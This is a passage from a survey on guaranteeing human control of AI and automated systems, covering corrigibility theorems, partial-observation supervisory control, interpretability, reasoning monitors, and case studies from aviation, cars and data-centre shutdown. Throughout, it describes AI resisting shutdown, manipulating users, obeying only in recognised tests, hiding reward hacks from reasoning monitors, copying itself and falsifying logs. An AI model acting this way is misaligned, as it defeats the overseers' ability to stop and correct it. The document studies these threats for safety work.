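Without the caution condition, a system could obey every command and still stay running by making itself indispensable, for instance by taking over an electricity network, so that nobody would dare to request a shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions does the person no harm on average.

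Carey and Everitt also show that good outcomes are not enough for control. Suppose the chatbot manipulates its users into giving the opposite of the instruction they should give, then does the opposite of what they say. It always shuts down when it should, but its users don't control it. If they came to care only about the chatbot following their instructions, it would still do the opposite. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are exactly what a system needs to avoid obstructing people when their wishes change, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

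Testers can check obedience from behaviour alone, although no number of tests can show that a system obeys with probability 1. They also have to decide what counts as shutting down, since an agent could delegate its work to other agents before it stops. Vigilance and caution are much harder to check because they depend on what is good for the person. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that satisfies all three conditions, but acknowledge that it requires knowing what is good for the person. Anyone who knew that could simply build a system that does what is best for them.

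### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi tries to avoid this problem by rewarding an agent directly for behaviour that keeps people in control. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights far enough apart that higher-ranked utilities take priority. The example weights below meet the theorem's conditions if the task is worth at most 1 point either way and every harmful side effect costs at least 0.1 before weighting.

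| Utility | Possible values | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference: wait for approval | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 400 |
| Switch access: keep the off switch working | 0 if the chance that it works doesn't change, otherwise down to −1 | 300 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 200 |
| Low impact: keep future options open | 0 for no impact, otherwise down to −1 | 100 |
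| Task | −1 to +1 | 1 |

An agent that acts without approval scores at most $-400+200+1=-199$. An agent that waits scores at least $400-200-100-1=99$, even if it lies and does badly at everything else. The agent therefore always waits, however sure it is that the person is wrong and whatever each of them knows. In a single round, this avoids the problems of the earlier games.

The theorem achieves this largely by assumption. An agent that gets more reward for waiting than for everything else will wait. The rules of the game also make the agent stop when the person chooses OFF, so the theorem cannot show that a real stop command works. The proof doesn't use the utility for switch access. It assumes that waiting never disables the switch, but the person might approve an action without realising that it will damage the switch.

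Nayebi also proves that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility in every environment, because an agent that could overwrite its reward with a higher one would do so. The weighted sum is also a single number, so the same argument would apply if the agent could overwrite it, a case the positive theorems don't cover.

A trained model would learn only approximations of the five utilities. Nayebi's abstract describes the permitted error as an average, but the theorem's limit applies to the largest error in any situation. With the example weights and perfect planning, guaranteeing a probability of failure below 1% in a single round requires an error of less than 0.02 in every situation, on a score with a range of about 1,600 points. Testers can measure an average error, but they can't test every situation.

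The guarantee becomes much weaker over several rounds. Nayebi's conditions hold only if the agent cares little about the future. Even in the best case, its discount factor must be below 1/3, so a reward ten steps away would count for less than 1/59,000 of an immediate one. But the agents most likely to gain from disabling a switch are those that plan far ahead. For them, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards but does not prove the result for any particular limit. The bound on failures also grows quickly, and after ten rounds it multiplies the learning error by a further factor of nearly 30,000.

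Nayebi separately models a gradual loss of human control as a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Even if the agent makes no mistakes, the theorem guarantees only that the meter has at most about a 99.5% chance of getting close to 1 within 100 rounds. The true risk may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

These results about incentives all assume that the designer knows the agent's objective. Training rewards a model for certain behaviour, but the model may learn a different objective that earned the same rewards. Nobody can yet inspect a large model and prove that it maximises Nayebi's five utilities, or the benefit to the person in the off-switch game.

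## Guarantees when the system's internal state cannot be seen

A model's true objective is a hidden state. Much simpler machines also have hidden states, and these can make a path to human control useless even though it exists.

### Two states behind one light

Suppose that in the four-state machine with the stop button, pressing stop during an update now destroys the controller. Suppose also that the panel shows the same green light whether the machine is working or updating, and that every update ends after one step.

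| State | Light | If someone presses stop | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: the machine works autonomously | green | $H$ | $A$ or $U$ |
| $U$: an update runs | green | $F$ | $A$ |
| $F$: the controller is destroyed | off | $F$ | $F$ |
| $H$: a person's commands determine what happens | blue | $H$ | $H$, or $A$ if the person hands the work back |

Until someone presses stop, the machine can only be in $A$ or $U$, and a path leads from each to $H$. Someone who could see the state could always bring the machine to $H$ in at most two steps, by pressing stop in $A$, or by waiting one step in $U$ and then pressing stop.

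Someone who sees only the green light has no such plan. The machine starts in $A$, so pressing stop immediately works. One step later it may be in $A$ or $U$, and waiting longer never reveals which, so pressing stop at any later time might destroy the controller.

The person can succeed with probability at least 1/2 by tossing a coin to choose between two consecutive steps, because updates never last two steps and so the machine is in $U$ during at most one of them. No plan can guarantee more, because the machine might alternate between $A$ and $U$ in an order that the person cannot predict. The person also cannot try again after a failure, whereas the operator and drone that picked radio channels at random could keep trying until they made contact.

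One fix is to show an amber light during updates, but the light must change without delay. If it lags by one step, green means only that the machine was in $A$ one step ago, so an update may have just begun. Amber would mean that an update has just ended and pressing is safe, but if the machine never updates again, a person could wait forever for amber.

The other repair is to have the controller store a button press made during an update and act on it afterwards. Pressing stop then leads to $H$ within two steps from both $A$ and $U$, so the person doesn't need to know which state the machine is in.

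### Keeping track of what the state could be

An operator who sees only some of what happens has to act on a state estimate, the set of all states consistent with the observations so far. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, define it as

$$\mathcal{E}(w)=\{\delta(s): P(s)=w\},$$

where $s$ is a possible history, $P(s)$ is what the observer sees of it, $\delta(s)$ is the state in which it ends, and $w$ is what the observer has actually seen. With the single green light, the estimate is $\{A\}$ at the start and $\{A,U\}$ from the next step on.

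The backward computation for enforceable control now works on estimates instead of states. It starts with a collection of the estimates that contain only human-controlled states, then adds an estimate if the person has an action after which every possible observation leads to an estimate already in the collection. With the single green light, it adds $\{A\}$ but never $\{A,U\}$, because pressing might lead to $F$ and waiting leads back to $\{A,U\}$. The amber light prevents $\{A,U\}$ from arising. With the improved button, the computation can add it.

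Cui and colleagues use estimates for a security property called opacity. A system is opaque if an intruder can never be certain that the system is in one of a set of secret states $X_S$, which means that $\mathcal{E}(w)\not\subseteq X_S$ for every observation $w$ the intruder might make. If the secret is that an update is running, the machine with the single green light is opaque. Hiding the state from an intruder can therefore hide it from the operator too, unless the operator has a separate signal.

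A system with $n$ states has $2^n-1$ possible estimates, not counting the empty set, which is 15 for four states and more than $10^{15}$ for 50. Many of these may never arise, but even a small system can produce a huge number of them. Suppose a machine beeps high or low at every step, and at any high beep it may silently start a background job that lasts 30 steps. It has 31 states, one for being idle and one for each stage of the job. Whether the job could now be at stage 12 depends on whether the twelfth most recent beep was high, and the same holds for every other stage, so each of the $2^{30}$ (about a billion) possible patterns of the last 30 beeps gives a different estimate.

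Tracking one estimate while the machine runs is easy, since the list never has more than 31 entries. A guarantee is harder to compute because it requires checking every estimate in advance.

### Supervisors that miss some events

In supervisory control, the test for whether a supervisor can see enough to enforce a requirement is called observability. *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2022) gives the standard definition. If two permitted histories look the same to the supervisor, and a controllable event could happen after either, the requirement must allow the event after both or neither. The requirement "allow stop in $A$ but forbid it in $U$" fails this test with the single green light, so no supervisor can enforce it exactly.

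Engineers can choose a stricter requirement, such as never allowing stop, but there may be no single least restrictive choice. Two requirements can each be observable even though the requirement that permits everything allowed by either one is not. Engineers can avoid this problem by requiring normality, meaning that what the supervisor sees is always enough to tell whether a history is permitted. A least restrictive normal requirement always exists, although it may forbid more than necessary.

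Missing information can also remove the way back to human control. Saeidi, Afzalian and Gharavian (2017), in *Optimal Non-blocking Decentralized Supervisory Control Using G-Control Consistency*, warn that a nonblocking supervisor designed with full observation may block when it sees only some events. Suppose the warehouse cart can return to the dock through an east door or a west door, and a forklift always blocks one of them. A supervisor that sees the forklift disables only the blocked door. If it cannot see the forklift, it has to disable both doors to rule out a collision, and the cart never gets back to the dock.

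Saeidi and colleagues describe solving this by choosing the observed events so that they satisfy the observer property. This property requires that the system be able to finish its task in every way that seems possible from the observations, whatever unobserved events have occurred. The warehouse fails this condition because a return through the east door seems possible even when the forklift is there. A sensor that reports the forklift's position would fix this.

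### Forcing a stop without knowing the state

These supervisors can only forbid events, but an emergency stop has to force one. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) studies supervisors that can force events but observe only some of them. Emergency shutdown is one of the paper's motivating examples.

A supervisor has to make the same decision after all histories that look the same to it. If it forces a halt to prevent an accident in one state, it also interrupts harmless work in every other state in the estimate. Tong and Cai's condition, forcing consistency, describes when this is acceptable. For each observation $w$ there must be a set $F(w)$ of events to force, such that after every permitted history that looks like $w$:

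- if any event in $F(w)$ is possible, the possible events in $F(w)$ are exactly the ones that the requirement permits next;
- if none of them is possible, the requirement permits everything that could happen next.

They prove that a supervisor can achieve a requirement exactly if and only if the requirement is forcing consistent.

Suppose that once a person asks for control, the next event must be a stop that does no damage. With the original button and the single green light, no choice of $F(w)$ works for the estimate $\{A,U\}$. Forcing stop could destroy the controller, and forcing nothing would let the machine keep working. With the button that stores a press, forcing stop satisfies the condition in both states. The theorem also covers a halt command that is unavailable in some states. If the supervisor cannot rule out such a state, the requirement has to permit everything that could happen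 there.

When a supervisor can force events, there is in general no single least restrictive supervisor, as Tong and Cai show. In an example adapted from theirs, a machine silently enters either a normal mode, in which it can work or halt, or a faulty mode, in which it can halt or cause an accident. The supervisor cannot tell the modes apart, but it can force the choice of mode at the start. It could force normal mode and then let the machine work, or it could allow both modes and force a halt in each. The first option permits work and the second permits the faulty mode, but no supervisor can safely permit both.

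A program can check forcing consistency by building all the estimates and trying every set of forcible events for each one. If halt is the only forcible event, each estimate has only two sets to try, but the number of estimates may still be exponential. The theorem also leaves out nonblocking, so a forced halt could satisfy it and still leave a machine that nobody can command, like the frozen robot arm.

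### How hard it is to find a plan

If one person faces a system with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide whether that person has a plan guaranteed to reach human control, even if the person cannot tell some of the states apart. John Reif proved in 1984 that this problem is complete for exponential time, so any algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. With full observation, the time is proportional to the size of the system.

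The question can become undecidable when two people see different things. Gary Peterson and Reif proved this in 1979 for teams whose members cannot share what they see, such as a technician beside a robot and a remote operator with a camera after the voice link between them has failed. The result applies when neither person sees everything the other sees, both can remember everything they have seen, and there is no limit on the number of steps. If one of them sees everything the other does, the question is decidable, although answering it can take an extremely large amount of computation. Letting them talk freely makes them equivalent to one person, much as communication removed the AI's reason to bypass the person in the partially observable off-switch game.

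A deadline also makes the problem decidable, because it leaves only finitely many plans, though there can be a great many. Suppose a person chooses between two actions at each step and sees one of two lights after each action. A plan for four steps specifies 15 choices, so there are $2^{15}=32{,}768$ plans. A plan for ten steps specifies 1,023 choices, which gives about $9\times10^{307}$ plans.

Deadlines also matter when a plan only has to succeed with some probability. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, without a deadline, no algorithm can always decide whether even one person has a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability, such as 99%. An algorithm can decide this if the deadline is fixed. These results are a good reason to ask for control within a bounded time when the state is hidden.

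Simplifying the model may help, but only if the simplification preserves which histories the operator can tell apart. Komenda and Masopust study one such condition, called observation consistency. They prove that checking it is PSPACE-hard for finite models, so in practice it may take exponential time, and they leave open whether it is decidable for these models at all. For a slightly richer class of models, they prove that it is undecidable. They recommend two stricter conditions that are easy to check: either the simplified model keeps every event that the operator can observe, or the operator can observe every event that the simplified model keeps.

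### Detecting a hidden fault in time

Sometimes an operator doesn't need to know the exact state, only whether a particular fault has happened. A fault is diagnosable if the observations always reveal it within some fixed number of steps. Formally, there must be a number $n$ such that, for every history $s$ that ends in the fault and every continuation $t$ of at least $n$ steps,

$$P(w)=P(st)\ \Rightarrow\ w\text{ contains the fault}.$$

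In other words, no fault-free history $w$ can look the same as the faulty one for more than $n$ steps after the fault.

Suppose a machine's control link can fail while its light stays green. If nobody tries to use the link, the machine will look the same as one with a working link forever, so the fault is not diagnosable. If the control panel sends a test message every 10 seconds and the machine must reply within 2 seconds, the operator learns of the failure within 12 seconds.

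Engineers can check diagnosability without building all the estimates. They examine pairs of states to search for two endless runs that look the same, only one of which contains the fault. A model with 22,000 states, about the size of the largest model of the robot and spot welder, has at most 484 million pairs to examine but about $10^{6622}$ possible estimates.

A fault must also be detected while there is still time to regain control. If a damaged battery leaves a drone with 60 seconds in which it can still fly home, and its operator needs 15 seconds to react, the fault must become visible within 45 seconds. If it took two minutes to show up, the fault would still be diagnosable, but the operator would learn of it too late to bring the drone back.

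An AI model that obeys stop commands only in tests it recognises is like the machine with the failed link, because in those tests it behaves the same way as a model that always obeys.

### Neural networks: readable numbers, uncertain meaning

A neural network's developer can read every number inside it, so a state estimate based on those numbers would contain just one state. But to use that estimate, someone would have to know whether a model in that state will obey a stop command, and the developer can't read that directly from the numbers.

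*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a language model's internal values, called activations, into text. One language model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to rebuild them from that description. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt values as close as possible to the originals. When they applied the method to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. They confirmed their findings with other methods.

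This could help testers who need to know which of their trials the model recognised as tests. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so two models trained together could in principle settle on descriptions that preserve the numbers but mislead a human reader. An operator who used the descriptions as a warning would be relying on a method that has been right in several checks but that nobody fully understands.

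Researchers disagree about how much more of a model's internal state people can learn to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but Cammarata attributes much of the evidence for this to ordinary and mostly fixable problems. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but later improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99–100% with the same size and training data. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis.

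Two large laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a change from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on practical safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards research that can help within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already builds monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

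Even if Cammarata is right, understanding most neurons would not be enough for a guarantee. Someone would still have to show that the monitor flags every combination of activations that leads a model to resist a stop command.

### Written reasoning as a signal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey worries that this written reasoning is becoming less informative, because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

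Training can also make the signal worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

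| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% (relative) |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% (relative) |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen slightly fewer hacks even though the total had risen.

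This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, but there is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning. Google concluded that developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Doing so is like penalising a machine whenever its amber light comes on, which might make it update less often or might just teach it to update under a green light.

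Avoiding such penalties is not enough to make the signal trustworthy. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. A model with this ability might be able to make its reasoning look harmless, although the score does not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this.

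### Gates that halt when they cannot see

Two recent proposals accept that the governing software will never see everything and try to act cautiously anyway.

In *Reconstructive Authority Model*, Fernandez (2026) proposes a gate that checks afresh before every action whether it has enough information to permit that action. For a bank transfer, the gate might need to confirm the user's identity, normal behaviour, legal compliance and a consistent context. If it cannot confirm all of these, it halts or allows a more limited action. Fernandez contrasts this with attestation, which proves that nobody has tampered with the observed part of the state but not that this part is sufficient.

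In Fernandez's simulation, an attestation system had access to a tenth of the relevant state, and 42.3% of the actions it carried out were invalid. The proposed gate allowed no invalid actions and blocked no valid ones. But a gate can be right every time only if its information completely determines whether an action is valid, and Fernandez explains that the gate's rule matched the simulation's definition of a valid action. The published rule checks four parts of the state, and a quarter of the simulated changes affected a fifth part that it never checks, so the perfect score depends on those changes not making actions invalid by themselves.

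Fernandez also treats halting as the safe choice. The simulation counts valid actions lost to unnecessary halts, but not harm that halting causes. On the machine with the single green light, a rule to halt whenever the state is unknown would sometimes destroy the controller.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes RiskGate, which uses an agent's past behaviour to estimate hidden risk. It looks for changes in what the agent does, unequal treatment of different groups, and suspicious sequences, such as five transfers just below a reporting limit. It allows an action only if the evidence that the agent is behaving normally outweighs the estimated hidden risk by a margin. As the risk grows, RiskGate can tighten its limits or choose STOP, but it can never loosen its limits.

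Marín and Chaudhary prove that the system always has an acceptable option, because it can stay within its limits or choose STOP. The proof assumes that STOP is available in every state and counts every state after STOP as acceptable. The model does not cover what happens after STOP, when people are supposed to take over. As with the HALT action in Baheri and Wei's shield, engineers would have to establish separately that STOP works as assumed.

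RiskGate also predicts how long the agent has before it breaks its limits, and this prediction can be too optimistic. It combines three safety margins into an index with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then extends the recent trend to zero. Suppose the first margin is 0.4 and falling by 0.034 per second, while the others stay at 0.8. The index is

$$0.5\times0.4+0.3\times0.8+0.2\times0.8=0.6$$

and falls by 0.017 per second, so the system predicts about 35 seconds. But the first margin reaches zero after 12. Marín and Chaudhary call their estimate conservative because it is an upper bound on the time remaining. For someone who has to intervene before the limit, a lower bound would be the cautious choice. RiskGate does check each margin separately as well, which can give an earlier warning.

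The three kinds of evidence may not cover every hidden risk either. Marín and Chaudhary conjecture that they do, but say that some forms of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, may be an exception. An agent that behaves normally until it causes harm would produce no trend to detect. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested the system on real agents.

### Inferring the state or making the stop work anyway

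The amber light and the improved button correspond to two ways of dealing with an AI model whose internal state is unclear. Developers can try to infer whether the model will cooperate, or they can build a stop that works whether it cooperates or not. If a stop takes effect in one step, the second approach requires

$$\forall x\in R:\ \mathrm{Post}(x,\mathit{stop})\subseteq H,$$

where $R$ is the set of reachable states and $\mathrm{Post}(x,\mathit{stop})$ contains every state that could follow a stop command in $x$. This condition doesn't mention observations at all, because the person can press stop in any state.

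For an agent that works through software tools, such a stop could be a separate service that cancels the agent's passwords and closes its connections. The model's intentions then matter only if the model can interfere with that service or act through some other route. A copy that the agent has started on another company's computer would be such a route, so $R$ has to include states in which copies exist, unless engineers can show that the agent cannot create them. People may find it easier to check computers and networks for copies than to check a model's objective.

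The state of the agent's work can be hidden too. If an agent is halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, cutting its connection might leave some records in neither place. Many databases can avoid this by grouping changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. The operator can then stop the agent without knowing how far it has got. Not every action allows this. If the agent is stopped halfway through sending a batch of emails, nobody can recall the ones already sent.

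A stop that works in every state still doesn't tell anyone when to use it, and this is where imperfect monitors help. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 100 of 100,000 sessions, and its developers can choose between two settings for a monitor:

| Setting | Harmful sessions caught | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 90% caught, 1% false alarms | 90 | 10 | 999 |
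| Sensitive: 99% caught, 10% false alarms | 99 | 1 | 9,990 |

If every stop risks losing customer records, nearly 10,000 false alarms would be unacceptable, and the developers may have to tolerate ten missed sessions. If a stop loses only a few minutes of work, they can use the sensitive setting.

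## Records from aircraft, automated vehicles and data centres

A monitor's warning or a stop button helps only if someone responds as the designers expected. Proofs of enforceable control assume the person knows the machine's state, has a plan and can carry it out. Accident reports, driving experiments and studies of emergency powers offer evidence on whether real pilots, drivers and officials can do this.

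### Mode confusion

In many machines, the same control does different things in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the operator thinks the machine is in one mode but it is in another. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators.

An MD-88 airliner was climbing to 5,000 feet. The captain had armed "altitude capture", which tells the autopilot to level off at the chosen height. Just after 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched itself into a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. Before the switch, this would only have changed how fast the aircraft climbed, but now it also cancelled the smooth levelling-off, leaving the autopilot with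 no instruction to stop climbing. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute before the captain noticed and levelled it off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby found the problem with the model-checking tool Murφ. He modelled the autopilot's modes together with a plausible belief about them, namely that altitude capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot turns it off. Murφ then searched for a state in which the belief and the autopilot disagreed about whether the aircraft would level off. Three steps are enough:

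| Step | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects to level off? | Will it level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms altitude capture | climb | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen height | smooth levelling-off | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot changes the rate of climb | climb | no | yes | no |

The model has 16 combinations of values, far fewer than the nuclear control programs. Rushby does not know how closely the model matches the real autopilot, and nobody can read a pilot's beliefs directly. The method can therefore find likely confusions but cannot prove that there are none. It complements tests with pilots, who can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

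Unlike the nuclear plant logic that ignored operators' commands, the autopilot responded to every input. The failed assumption was that the true state is among those the person considers possible. Someone looking at the single green light knows an update may be running, but the captain had no reason to think altitude capture was off. The autopilot signalled the change by blanking one small window on a display, but nobody could have read that in a tenth of a second.

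### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was far too high relative to the oncoming air. This triggered MCAS, software that lowers the nose by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

The pilots could override MCAS. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020) explains that switches on the control wheel could stop or reverse MCAS, although it could act again five seconds after the pilots released the switches. Two cut-out switches could remove power from the stabiliser's motor. After that, neither MCAS nor the pilots' electric switches could move the stabiliser, and the pilots could adjust it only by turning a wheel by hand. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column also blocks electric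 nose-down movement, but the MAX disabled that protection while MCAS was active.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. In the table, a lower stabiliser position means that the stabiliser pushes the nose down harder.

| Time | Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
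| 5:40:00 | MCAS acts for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 5:40:14 | The captain uses the electric switches for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 5:40:22 | MCAS acts again, and the captain reverses it | down, then back to 2.3 |
| 5:40:38 | The crew most likely use the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 5:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 5:41:49 | The first officer tries the hand wheel and soon reports that it is not working | little change |
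| 5:43:11 | With the power back on, the crew make two brief electric inputs | 2.3 |
| 5:43:21 | MCAS acts for 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 5:43:44 | The recordings end | about 1 |

The cut-out stopped MCAS, but it left the stabiliser badly out of position, and the pilots could no longer correct it electrically. For two and a half minutes they held the nose up by pulling on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds.

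At that speed, turning the wheel by hand was impractical. According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, the investigators calculated that the crew needed 40 turns. The necessary force was 42 to 53 pounds by Boeing's figures, but in simulator trials the wheel would not move above 220 knots with the stabiliser so far out of position. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots when the crew used the cut-out, and it kept accelerating because the engines were still at take-off thrust.

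A model without airspeed could include a step from "MCAS off" to "pilot adjusts the stabiliser by hand" and satisfy the path property, but in the real aircraft pilots could take that step only at lower speeds or with the stabiliser closer to its proper position. The crew therefore had to slow down, or correct the stabiliser electrically before cutting the power.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew's actions contributed to the crash. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry on an aviation safety website, summarises the dispute. Ethiopia's report names the repeated MCAS commands as the only probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and counted their inadequate use of electric trim and engine thrust as another cause. France's investigators also criticised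 the crew's actions, including those before MCAS first activated.

If the US board is right, a plan for regaining control existed early in the flight, but this crew may not have been able to find and follow it. Within seconds of take-off, the captain's control column was shaking to warn of a stall and his instruments disagreed with the first officer's. The assumption that failed was about people as well as hardware. *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), found that the crews in this accident and an earlier one did not react as Boeing had assumed. It also found that multiple alerts had added to their workload and that their training on MCAS was inadequate.

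The redesign relies less on that assumption. According to EASA, the new software stops any unintended nose-down command that the crew could not easily correct by hand. EASA judged the remaining forces on the wheel acceptable, given new procedures and training. This resembles run-time assurance, with a pilot as the backup.

Successful overrides can go unreported, which makes it hard to tell from accident reports how often overrides work. Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash of October 2018 found that the aircraft had had the same problem on its previous flight, when the crew used the cut-out switches, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. The crew's maintenance entry mentioned neither the cut-out nor the shaking control column, and the aircraft crashed the next day. Without the crash, few people would have heard of this successful override. Ten known failures would mean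 a failure rate of 50% if there were ten unreported successes, but about 0.1% if there were 10,000.

### Ten seconds to take over a car

An automated car may have to return control to a driver who has been doing something else. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorway-type roads while the driver stays in the seat. The regulation took effect in 2021 with a maximum speed of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h in 2023.

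When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it must issue a transition demand, a warning for the driver to take over. It must keep driving in the meantime and make the warning more insistent after at most 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure. In this manoeuvre, it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

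If the car keeps a constant speed for those 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², an unresponsive driver has these consequences:

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

The guarantee is that either a person takes over or the car stops. These figures do not amount to bounded-time control, because after 19 seconds the car may be stationary with its driver asleep. Ten seconds is also the earliest the manoeuvre may normally begin, not a deadline for starting it.

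Most drivers respond within that time in experiments. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. But the slowest drivers matter more for a guarantee. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no emergency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some of them might have responded faster in an emergency, but a car following the UN rule could have stopped before the slowest one took over.

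The results also depend on what counts as taking over. Researchers often measure the time to the driver's first steering or braking movement. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Ten seconds is usually enough if "human-controlled" means that someone has a hand on the wheel, but it may not be if it means that the person is driving as well as usual.

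The rule also assumes that the car can detect its limits early enough to give those 10 seconds of warning. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately, and its other functions may already be impaired. Simulator studies of drivers cannot test this assumption, because the experimenters decide when the warning comes.

Records from cars on the road could provide better evidence than accident reports. The regulation requires each car to record transition demands, driver overrides and minimum-risk manoeuvres, so with enough records researchers could count successful takeovers as well as failures. They would still need other data to tell whether a driver who took over quickly also drove safely, and the logs would not show when a car should have given a warning but didn't.

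### Cutting the power to a data centre

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, published by Brown University in October, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that US federal and state officials could not both quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a dangerous AI system, which is a commonly suggested way to stop one. They consider a system on identifiable hardware that is only moderately dangerous, because officials might disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency.

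They describe cutting the power as the last of six responses, each of which can fail:

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The AI's developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | The developer or a cloud provider | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
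| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data-centre companies | They miss a connection, or the legal powers do not fit |
| Cut the grid supply | A utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

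In the main example, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates credentials for itself and sends the company false logs. The model's developer cannot shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version or its hardware.

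Finding the building where an agent is running could be hard. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the agent could be in any of a large number of smaller, less visible facilities. Even if the building were found, cutting its grid connection might not stop the agent. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power, as intended.

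Legal authority is also uncertain. If the companies involved refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the most realistic way to force a shutdown. They call cutting the grid supply "at best a weak backstop". A power cut can succeed only if

$$t_{\mathrm{locate}}+t_{\mathrm{order}}+t_{\mathrm{backup}}<t_{\mathrm{move}},$$

where the terms on the left are the times needed to find the system, obtain and carry out an order, and exhaust the backup power, and $t_{\mathrm{move}}$ is the time the agent needs to establish itself elsewhere. Suppose officials find it in 6 hours and cut the grid supply 48 hours later, and the generators have fuel for 24 hours. The total is 78 hours, which is fast enough if the agent needs a week to move but not if it needs a day. Operators might also refuel the generators.

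The six responses are not independent. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could persuade or deceive the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring, and compromise the computers that would carry out the order.

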